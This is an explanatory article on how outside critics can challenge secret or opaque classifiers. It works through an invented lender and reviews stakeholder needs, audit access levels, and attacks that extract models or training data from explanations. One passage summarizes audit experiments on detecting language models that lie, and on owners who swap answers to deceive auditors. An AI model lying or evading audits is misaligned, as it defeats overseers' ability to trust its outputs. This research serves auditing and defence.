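# Explaining black-box classifications to outside critics when model weights are restricted

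## Background on classifiers, restricted weights and explanations

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category. Lenders use classifiers to decide which loan applications to refuse, benefit agencies use them to flag claims for investigation, employers use them to screen applicants, and AI companies use them to block certain requests to their services. These organisations usually keep their models' inner workings private. An outsider who believes a classification is mistaken then has to argue from the decision, perhaps some further outputs, or an explanation that the organisation has supplied. Researchers have devised many ways to produce such explanations, but they disagree about whether the explanations give an outsider enough information to challenge a classification.

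A classifier works from features, the recorded facts about a case. For a loan applicant these might be income, debts and payment history. In the most common design, the model combines the features into a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. The side of the threshold a case falls on determines its label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning writes this as f(x) = 1 if r(x) > t, and 0 otherwise, where x is the features, r the score and t the threshold. Its simplest illustration is the body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Labelling everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes could turn it into a classifier. Anyone can read the formula, but the classifier still makes systematic errors because the index runs too high for tall people.

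The threshold reflects a choice about which mistakes to tolerate. Suppose the score is the probability that an applicant will repay. If approving a bad loan costs the lender as much as refusing a good one, the best threshold is one half; if approving a bad loan costs more, the best threshold is higher. A refused applicant may therefore dispute either the score or the threshold. Scores themselves are open to doubt. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across the three big US credit bureaus.

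Weights are the learned numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. A simple scoring formula has about one weight per feature, which sets how much that feature counts. A large neural network has billions of weights. In both cases, training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of past examples.

The model owner is the organisation that holds the weights and controls who may query or inspect the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the output to make a decision, and it is often a different firm. This matters to a complainant because the bank that refused a loan may know little about the software that recommended the refusal. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites a British survey in which half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied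 on third-party models. It adds that the vendors of such models may be reluctant to explain how a model works or how they trained it.

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender decides on loans using an applicant's income, debt and home address. It subtracts half of the debt from the income, both in thousands, and approves the loan if the result is at least 20, or at least 30 if the applicant lives in area B.

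Ana has an income of 32, a debt of 10 and an address in area B. Her value is 32 − 5 = 27, so the lender refuses her. With the same finances and an address in area A, she would have got the loan with 7 to spare. Ana sees the refusal, but not the calculation or the effect of her address.

The weights in this classifier are 1 for income and −½ for debt, and the threshold depends on the applicant's area. The lender could get the same decisions by subtracting 10 from the value of anyone in area B and using a threshold of 20 for everyone. Ana would score 17 and still fail, but the lender could truthfully tell her that it applies a single threshold to all its customers. A true statement about the inside of a model can mislead someone who does not know what else the model contains.

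The area rule may or may not be unfair. Borrowers in area B may have defaulted more often, or the address may stand in for something the lender never recorded. Guidotti and colleagues describe such a proxy at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which screened applicants with a computer program in the 1970s and 1980s. The program used no information about ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities of getting an interview. Nobody can raise that possibility with Ana's lender without first learning that the address affects the decision.

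### Secret models and unreadable models

Ana's lender uses what people commonly call a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) separates two conditions the phrase covers: a model may be proprietary, or it may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. The two call for different remedies. The lender's model is secret but simple. Its whole rule fits into two sentences, and if the lender published them, a debt adviser could check the refusal by hand.

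COMPAS appears to be a real example of the same condition. Courts and parole authorities in the United States use this commercial score to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner released it.

A deep neural network, by contrast, passes the features through many layers of arithmetic, and no single weight has a meaning in terms of income or debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these networks often have more parameters than training examples, and that the parameters interact in ways that prevent anyone from conclusively tracing an output back to particular inputs. They add that the behaviour of large language models remains hard to assess even when the weights are public. Developers do not understand their models much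 better than outsiders do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs. It describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, which exists because people design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it.

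Two experiments from late 2026 bear on how much an outsider would gain from a network's published weights. Both followed a report by Takehi and colleagues at MIT that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, could look at the raw weights of a small game-playing network and name the game. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, which is tiny by current standards, and gave every weight as plain text to another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

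Claude did well at local arithmetic. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, it found that the outputs fell into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. It did badly at identifying the classes, and mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed changed the order of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Claude located the two groups in their new positions but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the well-known dataset's usual order. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact pattern may not hold up, but the errors are large.

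Tools help a great deal when a model works with network weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs to analyze the weights of small networks, and let it run a network up to 50 times per attempt. The tasks included reading, building and repairing networks. Astra passed 83% of 1,461 scored attempts, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the right answer. On tasks where success depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen, it passed 514 of 742 attempts (69%). A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

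An outside critic's question will often resemble those harder tasks. For example, whether a lender's network treats people in area B worse than their finances warrant depends on both the network's weights and who lives in area B, and the weights do not contain information about who lives there. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy but does not make the network any less complex. It does allow people with the right skills and software to start working through that complexity, and the software is improving quickly.

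Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read in the first place, and that lawmakers might forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs as well. The evidence includes a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, whose error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, by contrast, would let banks use complex models with safeguards, accepting that these can predict better but are harder to explain. Rudin's position looks stronger for a loan decision based on a handful of recorded facts, and weaker for images or free text, where deep networks have made their largest gains. However, it concerns what organisations ought to build, while Ana has to deal with the model her lender already uses.

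### Why owners restrict the weights

Owners give several reasons for keeping weights private. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could compute the predictions themselves. Applicants who knew the rule could arrange their affairs to pass it, though Rudin replies that in a well-designed system the only way to raise a credit score would be to become a better borrower. An attacker who has the weights of a fraud detector or a safety filter can search freely for inputs it fails to catch. Weights can also reveal private data, and Ahmed notes that researchers have methods for determining whether an example was in a model's training set.

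These reasons matter more in some cases than in others. The lender's formula is so short that it is unlikely to reveal anyone's loan record. Gaming is a more serious concern, because an applicant who knew about the area rule might give a cousin's address.

### Explanations after the fact

When the weights are private, or public and unreadable, outsiders mostly depend on post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that someone produces after the fact, by a method separate from the model. There are three main forms:

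- A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates another model's outputs, either over all inputs (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local surrogate).
- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output.
- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the classification, for instance that Ana would have got the loan with an income of 35.

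"Readable" usually means a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a linear formula, which Guidotti and colleagues found are the types the literature treats as understandable. Size also matters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a simplified account can be useful even when a model's owner has disclosed everything.

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the first for how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and the second for how far a person can be given reasons for its output. They mention that NIST, the American standards institute, uses the two words nearly the other way round.

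Because the method is separate from the model, its results can misdescribe the model. The usual measure for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, since a perfect imitation in readable form would make the original unnecessary. Even if a surrogate matches the lender's model on 90% of applicants, Ana does not know whether she is among the other 10%.

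A counterfactual can avoid this objection. The statement about an income of 35 is exactly true of the lender's rule. But Ana could earn 3 more, come back and get her loan without learning that a neighbour across the boundary in area B had needed 10 less.

Ana can do little to find this out alone. She has sent one application and received one answer. She does not even have black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs but nothing else. With it, she could try her own figures with a different address. Other outside critics, meaning anyone who scrutinises a classifier without working for its owner or deployer, may be able to find out more. A lawyer can demand documents, a journalist can collect refusals from many applicants, and a regulator may have the power to inspect the model. Each of them would still have to know what to ask for, and the lender or a court would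 have to decide how much to hand over. What must Ana, and those who act for people like her, be shown?

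## Who asks for an explanation, and what question each is asking

What the lender should show Ana depends on what she wants to find out, and a journalist or regulator looking into the same lender would want to find out something different. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They sort the people around a machine-learning system into six roles:

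- Creators build the system. They include the organisation that owns it and the engineers who do the work.
- Operators enter the data and receive the outputs. At a lender these are the staff who deal with customers.
- Executors make the decisions that the outputs inform. At a lender these are the senior employees who set the policy that the front desk passes on.
- Decision subjects are the people the decisions affect, such as Ana.
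- Data subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training, such as earlier borrowers.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system. For a loan, they might work for the financial regulator or an ombudsman.

The model owner is therefore a creator, and the deployer employs the operators and executors. One person can hold several roles.

Creators want to improve the system, and executors want to make good decisions. Decision subjects want to know the reason for a decision, often so they can challenge it or do better next time. This can put them in conflict with, for example, a lender that worries about applicants gaming its rule. Data subjects may want to know what would happen if they had their records deleted. Deletion would not change a neural network until someone retrained it.

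Examiners often investigate past decisions. Unlike most others who ask for an explanation, they need to see the original outputs and explanations, or test a version of the system that still responds as it did then. If Ana's lender has changed the threshold for area B since refusing her, an examiner who tests the current classifier will learn nothing reliable about her refusal.

Most outside critics other than the affected person fall into the examiner role. Tomsett and colleagues count lawyers appealing a defendant's bail decision as examiners, but do not mention journalists. In a second scheme, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, the same researchers (Preece, Harborne and colleagues) place journalists in a community of "ethicists", along with lawyers, social scientists and politicians. This community looks for fairness and accountability more than for technical quality. That describes their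 motives well enough, but it is too broad to help a lender decide what to show any of them.

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) divide the examiners into regulators, accident investigators, insurers, and lawyers and courts. They also ask when each group needs an explanation, and whether it should be local (about one output) or global (about the model as a whole). A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses it. A refused mortgage applicant needs a local one, at the time of the decision or afterwards. Her lawyer may want both, since evidence of systematic bias could support the individual complaint. This division is more useful for outside critics than the six roles, although it leaves out data subjects and journalists.

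Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that role schemes are too coarse and too static, and that some confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor with little training in machine learning may still need to examine single cases in detail. Ana's question could also change while her role stays the same. She starts by asking about one refusal, but if she hears that someone in area A with the same finances got a loan, she will start asking about a pattern.

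### Five critics of one lender

Starting from the question is therefore safer. The table gives a typical question for each kind of outside critic, using the invented lender as an example.

| Outside critic | Question | One decision or a pattern | Least information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person (Ana) | Was my refusal a mistake? | One decision | The figures the lender recorded for her, the rule it applied to them, and its reason for the rule |
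| Lawyer or advocate | Are there grounds to overturn the refusal? | One decision, often with a pattern as evidence | The same, plus the results of similar applicants in area A |
| Journalist or researcher | Does the lender treat area B worse? | A pattern | Decisions, finances and addresses for many applicants, or the results of matched test applications |
| Regulator | Is the rule lawful? | A pattern | The rule, the reason for it, default records by area, and its effect on groups the law protects |
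| Independent auditor | Does the classifier work as the lender says? | Both | The lender's claims, the classifier as it stood at the time, and a log of past decisions |

Nobody in the table strictly needs the weights of a neural network. The regulator and Ana need the lender's rule, which amounts to the model's weights and thresholds only because this model is so simple.

Ana is asking both whether the lender used the right figures and whether its rule is right. Suppose her debt was really 4 and someone typed 10. With the correct figure, her value would be 32 − 2 = 30, which is just enough in area B. She could spot the error in her own record, but she would need the rule to know that it was the reason she was refused. If the record is correct, the lender applied its rule properly, and any mistake is in the rule. To challenge the rule, she has to know that her address counted and why. Bhatt,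 Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report a similar view from a workshop of 33 developers, designers, legal experts and policymakers. Rental applicants, for instance, usually have some idea of which facts ought to matter, so an explanation that names the facts used can be enough to start a challenge.

Sometimes a general rule answers many individual questions. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes an Australian government algorithm that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Seasonal workers who had earned nothing while on benefits therefore appeared to have had an income, and received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed account of their own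 case.

The journalist doesn't need to know the lender's rule but does need the applicants' finances. A simple comparison of refusal rates might show a gap only because people in area B earn less. The sample also needs to include applicants whose income minus half their debt is at least 20 and below 30, since the lender treats the two areas differently only in that range. A sample of well-off applicants would show no difference.

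A gap between the areas gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that the rule is unlawful. According to Vredenburgh, US discrimination law takes this approach to hiring. If an employer hires members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group, officials treat this as evidence of discrimination, and the employer has to justify its procedure. People have to supply that justification because, as McDermid and colleagues stress, explanation methods can show how much a feature counts but not whether it should. A feature gets a large weight because it helped the model fit its training data, and only the developers can explain why they let the model use it.

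The auditor tests the owner's claims. If Ana's lender cited a single threshold to hide its area rule, an auditor who checked only the threshold would find nothing wrong, but one who resubmitted old applications with a different address would see some decisions change.

### Who received explanations in practice

Most of the people in the table did not get explanations from the organisations that Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues studied in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). The researchers interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, in two groups. The first was around twenty data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The second and more important group was around thirty people from about twenty organisations, whom the researchers asked how these organisations used explanations and who saw them. About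 half of this group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

The most common users of explanations were machine-learning engineers, who wanted to find faults in their own models. The study lists eight examples of explanations in use. In five, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight involved giving explanations to the people affected by the decisions.

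Some organisations had wanted to explain decisions to the people affected by them. One firm that worked with lenders could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". It gave them to the staff who made decisions and hoped to show them to applicants eventually. Ana would have known where to look if she had received a similar statement about her address. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and mostly picked out outliers.

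Other obstacles were less technical. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental correlation. An engineer can use such an explanation to repair the model, but it is awkward to show to a customer. Some explanations also risked revealing private data, and many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for.

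Nobody in the study reported using a global explanation in a deployed system. So even if the organisations had opened their tools to outsiders, the tools would have addressed Ana's question better than the journalist's or the regulator's.

The sample was not random. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they may well have been more interested in transparency than the average firm. The interviews also took place before large language models came into wide use. The 2020 workshop report repeats the conclusion that outsiders were not benefiting, but it relies on the same interviews.

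In *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues interviewed 71 people who developed or used language models at ten private organisations, including lawyers, product managers and end users. Of these, 53% wanted information about how developers had designed the model, and 47% wanted the system's rationale for an output. Only 2% brought up measures of fairness. The researchers did not count who received explanations, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the earlier finding.

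It does show that people can't always say what information they need. Several participants whose firms deployed AI systems said they did not know what harms the systems might cause, and so could not ask for the relevant information. Ana is in a worse position, since she does not work with the system and has no reason to suspect her address.

### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers doubt that outsiders need explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their case before arguing against it. London, writing about medicine, notes that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital prefers a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies trust in its results, even if nobody understands how it works. They require more than a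 good test score, so a system that rated criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan adds that investigators can find discrimination in the distribution of a model's outcomes without an explanation of the model.

Buijsman thinks these arguments share an idea of justice that Rawls illustrated with criminal trials. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. For loans, this would mean the lender owes Ana a procedure that is usually right about who will repay, and a mistake in her case would be bad luck.

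Krishnan's point is a good one for the journalist, but it helps Ana much less, because she cannot determine from a distribution of outcomes whether her own refusal was a mistake.

Buijsman's main reply accepts that outcomes are what matter. In important decisions, a person usually decides what to do with the model's output, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75%, apparently because they made less effort. Organisations also need to correct their mistakes, and a person who disputes the reasoning behind a decision has to know what the reasoning was.

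This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy figures, but a weaker argument for explanations. Buijsman admits that common kinds of explanation, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, although a few task-specific ones have helped. If an opaque system still produced better decisions after accounting for all this, the argument from outcomes would support using it.

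Other philosophers think explanations matter even when they do not improve outcomes. Vredenburgh starts from cases like that of Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a secret and complex scoring model that nobody could explain to them. People in this position lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They cannot comment usefully on the rules, plan their lives to meet them, or hold anyone to account for errors. Vredenburgh argues that institutions which people cannot realistically avoid must protect these abilities if they are to be fair and legitimate. Vaassen makes a related argument from personal autonomy. Lazar argues from democracy that those who use AI to exercise power over people owe them an explanation, even if they use the power well.

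Vredenburgh defends a fairly modest right. The lender would have to tell Ana its rule in general terms, the reasons for it, and what people can usually do to meet it. It would not have to reconstruct how the model processed her application. She should also have free access to an expert, who would see many cases and could notice patterns that she could not.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough without an explanation, using the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Several employers turned him down after a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that, but most applicants would not have known what the score meant or what to do about it.

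A more serious difficulty is that requiring explanations may make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it. Some decisions have no preset criteria, so the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way. Requiring true, checkable explanations would make these decisions less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may still require them in particular cases.

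Their argument is weak against Ana's lender, which fixed its criteria in advance and could publish them without changing any decisions, at least until applicants began to game them. It is stronger against a lender that uses a complex network. Vredenburgh would let that lender explain itself with a simplified rule, but concedes that such a rule can be somewhat inaccurate and can give people a false sense of understanding. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

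Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most of its forms. They think it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at achieving what its supporters want. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because nobody finds these errors without an explanation.

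Buijsman proposes a way to keep using opaque models and still give people like Ana an explanation. The final decision has to be explainable, but the model can be used in a way that leaves that decision to someone else. One health insurer pays a claim automatically if its AI system gives it a high enough score. An employee assesses all other claims without any help from the system, so a person can explain every rejection.

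If Ana's lender did this, a loan officer would consider her application afresh and could explain a refusal to her. But an applicant in area A with the same finances might get a loan automatically. A journalist comparing the two areas would need to see the approvals as well as the refusals, though Buijsman thinks that approvals need no explanation because nobody will contest them.

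## What each level of access shows an outsider and costs the model owner

A journalist who asks the lender for its approvals as well as its refusals is asking for more access. The usual scale starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as raw scores, and white-box access adds the weights and everything else inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats "outside-the-box" access as a separate kind. It covers documents, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, and someone could have all of these without being able to send the model any inputs. People like Ana, who see only decisions, have less than black-box access.

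| Access | Explanation methods an outsider can run | A question about the lender that stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions only | Comparisons between groups; a rough surrogate fitted to the known cases | Would Ana have got the loan at another address? |
| Black-box | Global and local surrogates; feature attributions that need only outputs; counterfactuals found by trial and error | Does the lender answer test applications with the model it really uses? |
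| Grey-box | The same methods with fewer queries, since a score shows how close each case came | How does the model get from the features to the score? |
| White-box | Attributions calculated from the model's internals; mechanistic interpretability | Why did the lender let the address count? |
| Outside-the-box | None alone, but records can show why developers made a choice and which data a pattern came from | What would a trained network do with a particular applicant? |

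### What an outsider can learn at each level

Decisions alone can show a pattern. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the COMPAS reoffending score gave more false alarms for Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same level of risk whatever the defendant's race. The two sides relied on the same underlying data and differed over the definition of fairness (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*), so seeing the formula would not have settled the dispute.

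An outsider who knows that a rule is linear can also work out some unpublished decisions. Suppose the lender refused Ana, who has an income of 32 and a debt of 10, but approved her neighbour in area B, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 16. The lender would then also refuse anyone in area B with an income of 24 and a debt of 4, even though that debt is much lower than Ana's. This is because the three cases lie on a straight line, with Ana's in the middle, and a straight line can cross the boundary of a linear rule only once. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for finding every case that a set of known decisions settles in this way, and a computer can check a new case against it quickly.

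One black-box query would answer Ana's question about her address, but only for the model that the lender was running at that moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, look at investigations that begin after something has gone wrong. They warn that an owner can update a model silently, after which nobody can reproduce an earlier result, so investigators should keep their queries, the responses, the times and the version number. They also expect black-box investigators to depend on surrogates and therefore to be less confident in their conclusions.

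With grey-box access, an outsider who sees the lender's scores can work out the weights in a few queries. Adding 1 to the income raises the score by 1, and adding 1 to the debt lowers it by a half. But scores alone can mislead. Ana's score is 27 wherever she lives, because her address affects only the threshold, so a critic who looked only at scores would conclude that the address has no effect. If the lender used the single-threshold version of its rule, the score would drop from 27 to 17 and the critic would notice at once.

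White-box access allows an outsider to calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each feature. Many feature attributions for neural networks start from gradients, and an auditor can also use them to search for inputs on which the model fails. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. The auditor could find examples of this through test conversations but could never show that there are none. If the auditor examined the model's internals and could not distinguish the two kinds of user, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. The same test could be used on a lender's network that might be inferring ethnicity from names or addresses.

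None of this explains why the lender made its choices, but outside-the-box access helps with that. Training data can also reveal problems that nobody would think to test for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew when they wrote, outside auditors of the leading AI models had received little else. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

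No finite number of queries can rule out a failure unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and auditors tend to miss rare failures. Queries also test the system as a whole, so if a lender ran a fraud filter before its loan model, an outsider could not tell which of them had refused an applicant. A developer that knows the test cases can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Explanation methods that use only queries can fail to identify which features cause an output, and a dishonest owner can exploit them to make harmful decisions look innocent.

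In one sense they are clearly right, since anyone with white-box access can also run every black-box test. It is uncertain how much the additional access is worth, and the answer likely depends on the model and the question. Many of the techniques they describe search for inputs that make image classifiers or language models misbehave. But Ana's lender uses only three features, so an outsider with enough queries could map its rule thoroughly without seeing inside the model.

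In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access on three audit tasks. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, starting with the output, then adding the raw score or word probabilities, and then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output). They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

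The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. More access to the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

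An auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone, because it is a difference between two average outputs, but the estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. If a lender approves about half of the applicants in each of two areas, an estimate of the gap in approval rates from two applicants per area will typically be off by about 0.5. With fifty per area, it will typically be off by about 0.1.

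In the second task, a dishonest owner receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer without looking suspicious. The probe had to detect these swaps among honest answers from 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries traces of the input the owner actually used. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so access was necessary for detection but did not make it reliable.

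The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to hidden layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01 on average. But these probes had learned to recognise lies that the models told on instruction. With full access and the most examples, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more access made them worse at detecting one of those other kinds.

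A journalist who wants to know whether the lender treats area B worse should therefore ask for more decisions before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects that the lender answers test applications dishonestly needs to see inside the model. This supports Casper and colleagues on some questions but not others, and the experiments don't test their whole argument. The classifiers in the first two tasks used five inputs and artificial data, and access stopped at the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues rely heavily on gradients and on fine-tuning (training a model further to bring out hidden abilities), and the probes could use neither. An auditor with the real weights could catch a swapped answer without a probe by running the query again and comparing the results.

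### What owners give away

The strongest reason for owners to refuse access is that outsiders may be able to work out the model. Suppose someone knows that the lender's rule is linear and collects two of its letters to applicants in area B. The lender told Ana, who has a debt of 10, that she would have needed an income of 35. It told another applicant, who has a debt of 4, that the figure was 32. Both points lie on the boundary between refusal and approval. The second applicant has 6 less debt and needs 3 less income, so each unit of debt cancels half a unit of income. The threshold in area B is therefore 35 − 5 = 30, which matches the other letter (32 − 2 = 30). If debt counts the same in area A, a third letter, to someone there with a debt of 10, would give a required income of 25, which puts that area's threshold at 20 and completes the rule the lender was keeping secret.

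Otto and colleagues prove that the number of counterfactuals an outsider needs to recover a linear rule depends on how the owner measures the smallest change that would reverse a decision. If the owner adds up the changes to each feature, the outsider needs at most one more counterfactual than there are features. If the owner uses straight-line distance, one counterfactual reveals the rule exactly. In that case, the lender's letter would tell Ana to earn 2.4 more and owe 1.2 less. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so these changes are in the same proportion as the weights, 1 and −½. Her new figures would be 34.4 and 8.8, and 34.4 − ½ × 8.8 is again 30.

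These proofs assume that the owner gives exact counterfactuals. If the owner adds a safety margin, so that a small change in Ana's circumstances would not undo the counterfactual, the number of queries only doubles. The result matters to real lenders because banking rules that emphasise explainability favour linear models, as Otto and colleagues note.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but explanations still make copying them much easier. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, copied image classifiers using gradients as the explanations. Copying a network that reads handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs, which some explanation tools do to get a clearer picture,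 gave practically no protection against copying.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model trained on census records, and the copy reached about 93% fidelity. Such a copy is a surrogate model, which a critic might also build to understand the classifier. The owner would have trouble telling the critic from a thief by their queries.

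Oksuz and colleagues also warn against reading too much into results like these, because a fair test compares the same attacker with and without the explanation, and many studies change other things at the same time. They find no type of explanation that is always unsafe. For example, attributions that helped copy simple models of tabular data were useless for copying image classifiers.

Explanations can also expose the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) gave an attacker a set of records, half of them from a model's training data, and measured how well it could pick those out. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. Small changes to those examples then have little effect on the output, so their gradients are small. The attacker can therefore guess that records with small gradients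 were in the training data.

The attack worked for shopping records and for hospital stays in Texas. Those models used hundreds or thousands of features and had partly memorised their training data. One was right 98% of the time on hospital stays it had been trained on and 52% of the time on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing for census records and diabetes patients, where the models were about as accurate on new cases as on training cases. A lender that records only a few facts about each applicant probably faces little risk from it.

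Explanations that show people training examples are far riskier. Shokri and colleagues could use them to reconstruct almost the whole training set for some kinds of data, and records of minorities were at particular risk. The insurer that wanted to show drivers the most influential past customers would have taken this risk. Publishing a surrogate can also expose training records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Naretto and colleagues in which attackers identified training records more successfully from surrogates than from black-box models.

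The person who receives an explanation may lose privacy too. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Luo and colleagues used Shapley values, a type of feature attribution, to reconstruct people's inputs on services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. If Ana gave a journalist a report containing her Shapley values, she might also reveal details of her finances.

The evidence on gaming is thinner. Milli and colleagues count it among the valid reasons for secrecy, but they do not measure it in their experiments. Ana would need only one counterfactual, not the whole rule, to learn that she could reach the threshold of 30 by reducing her debt from 10 to 4. If she used her savings, she would owe less and probably be a safer borrower. If she borrowed the 6 from a relative and the lender never found out, she would get the loan while owing as much as before. If many applicants did this, recorded debt would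 become a worse guide to who repays. But the lender could respond by checking debts more carefully and still explain its decisions.

### How owners can limit the cost

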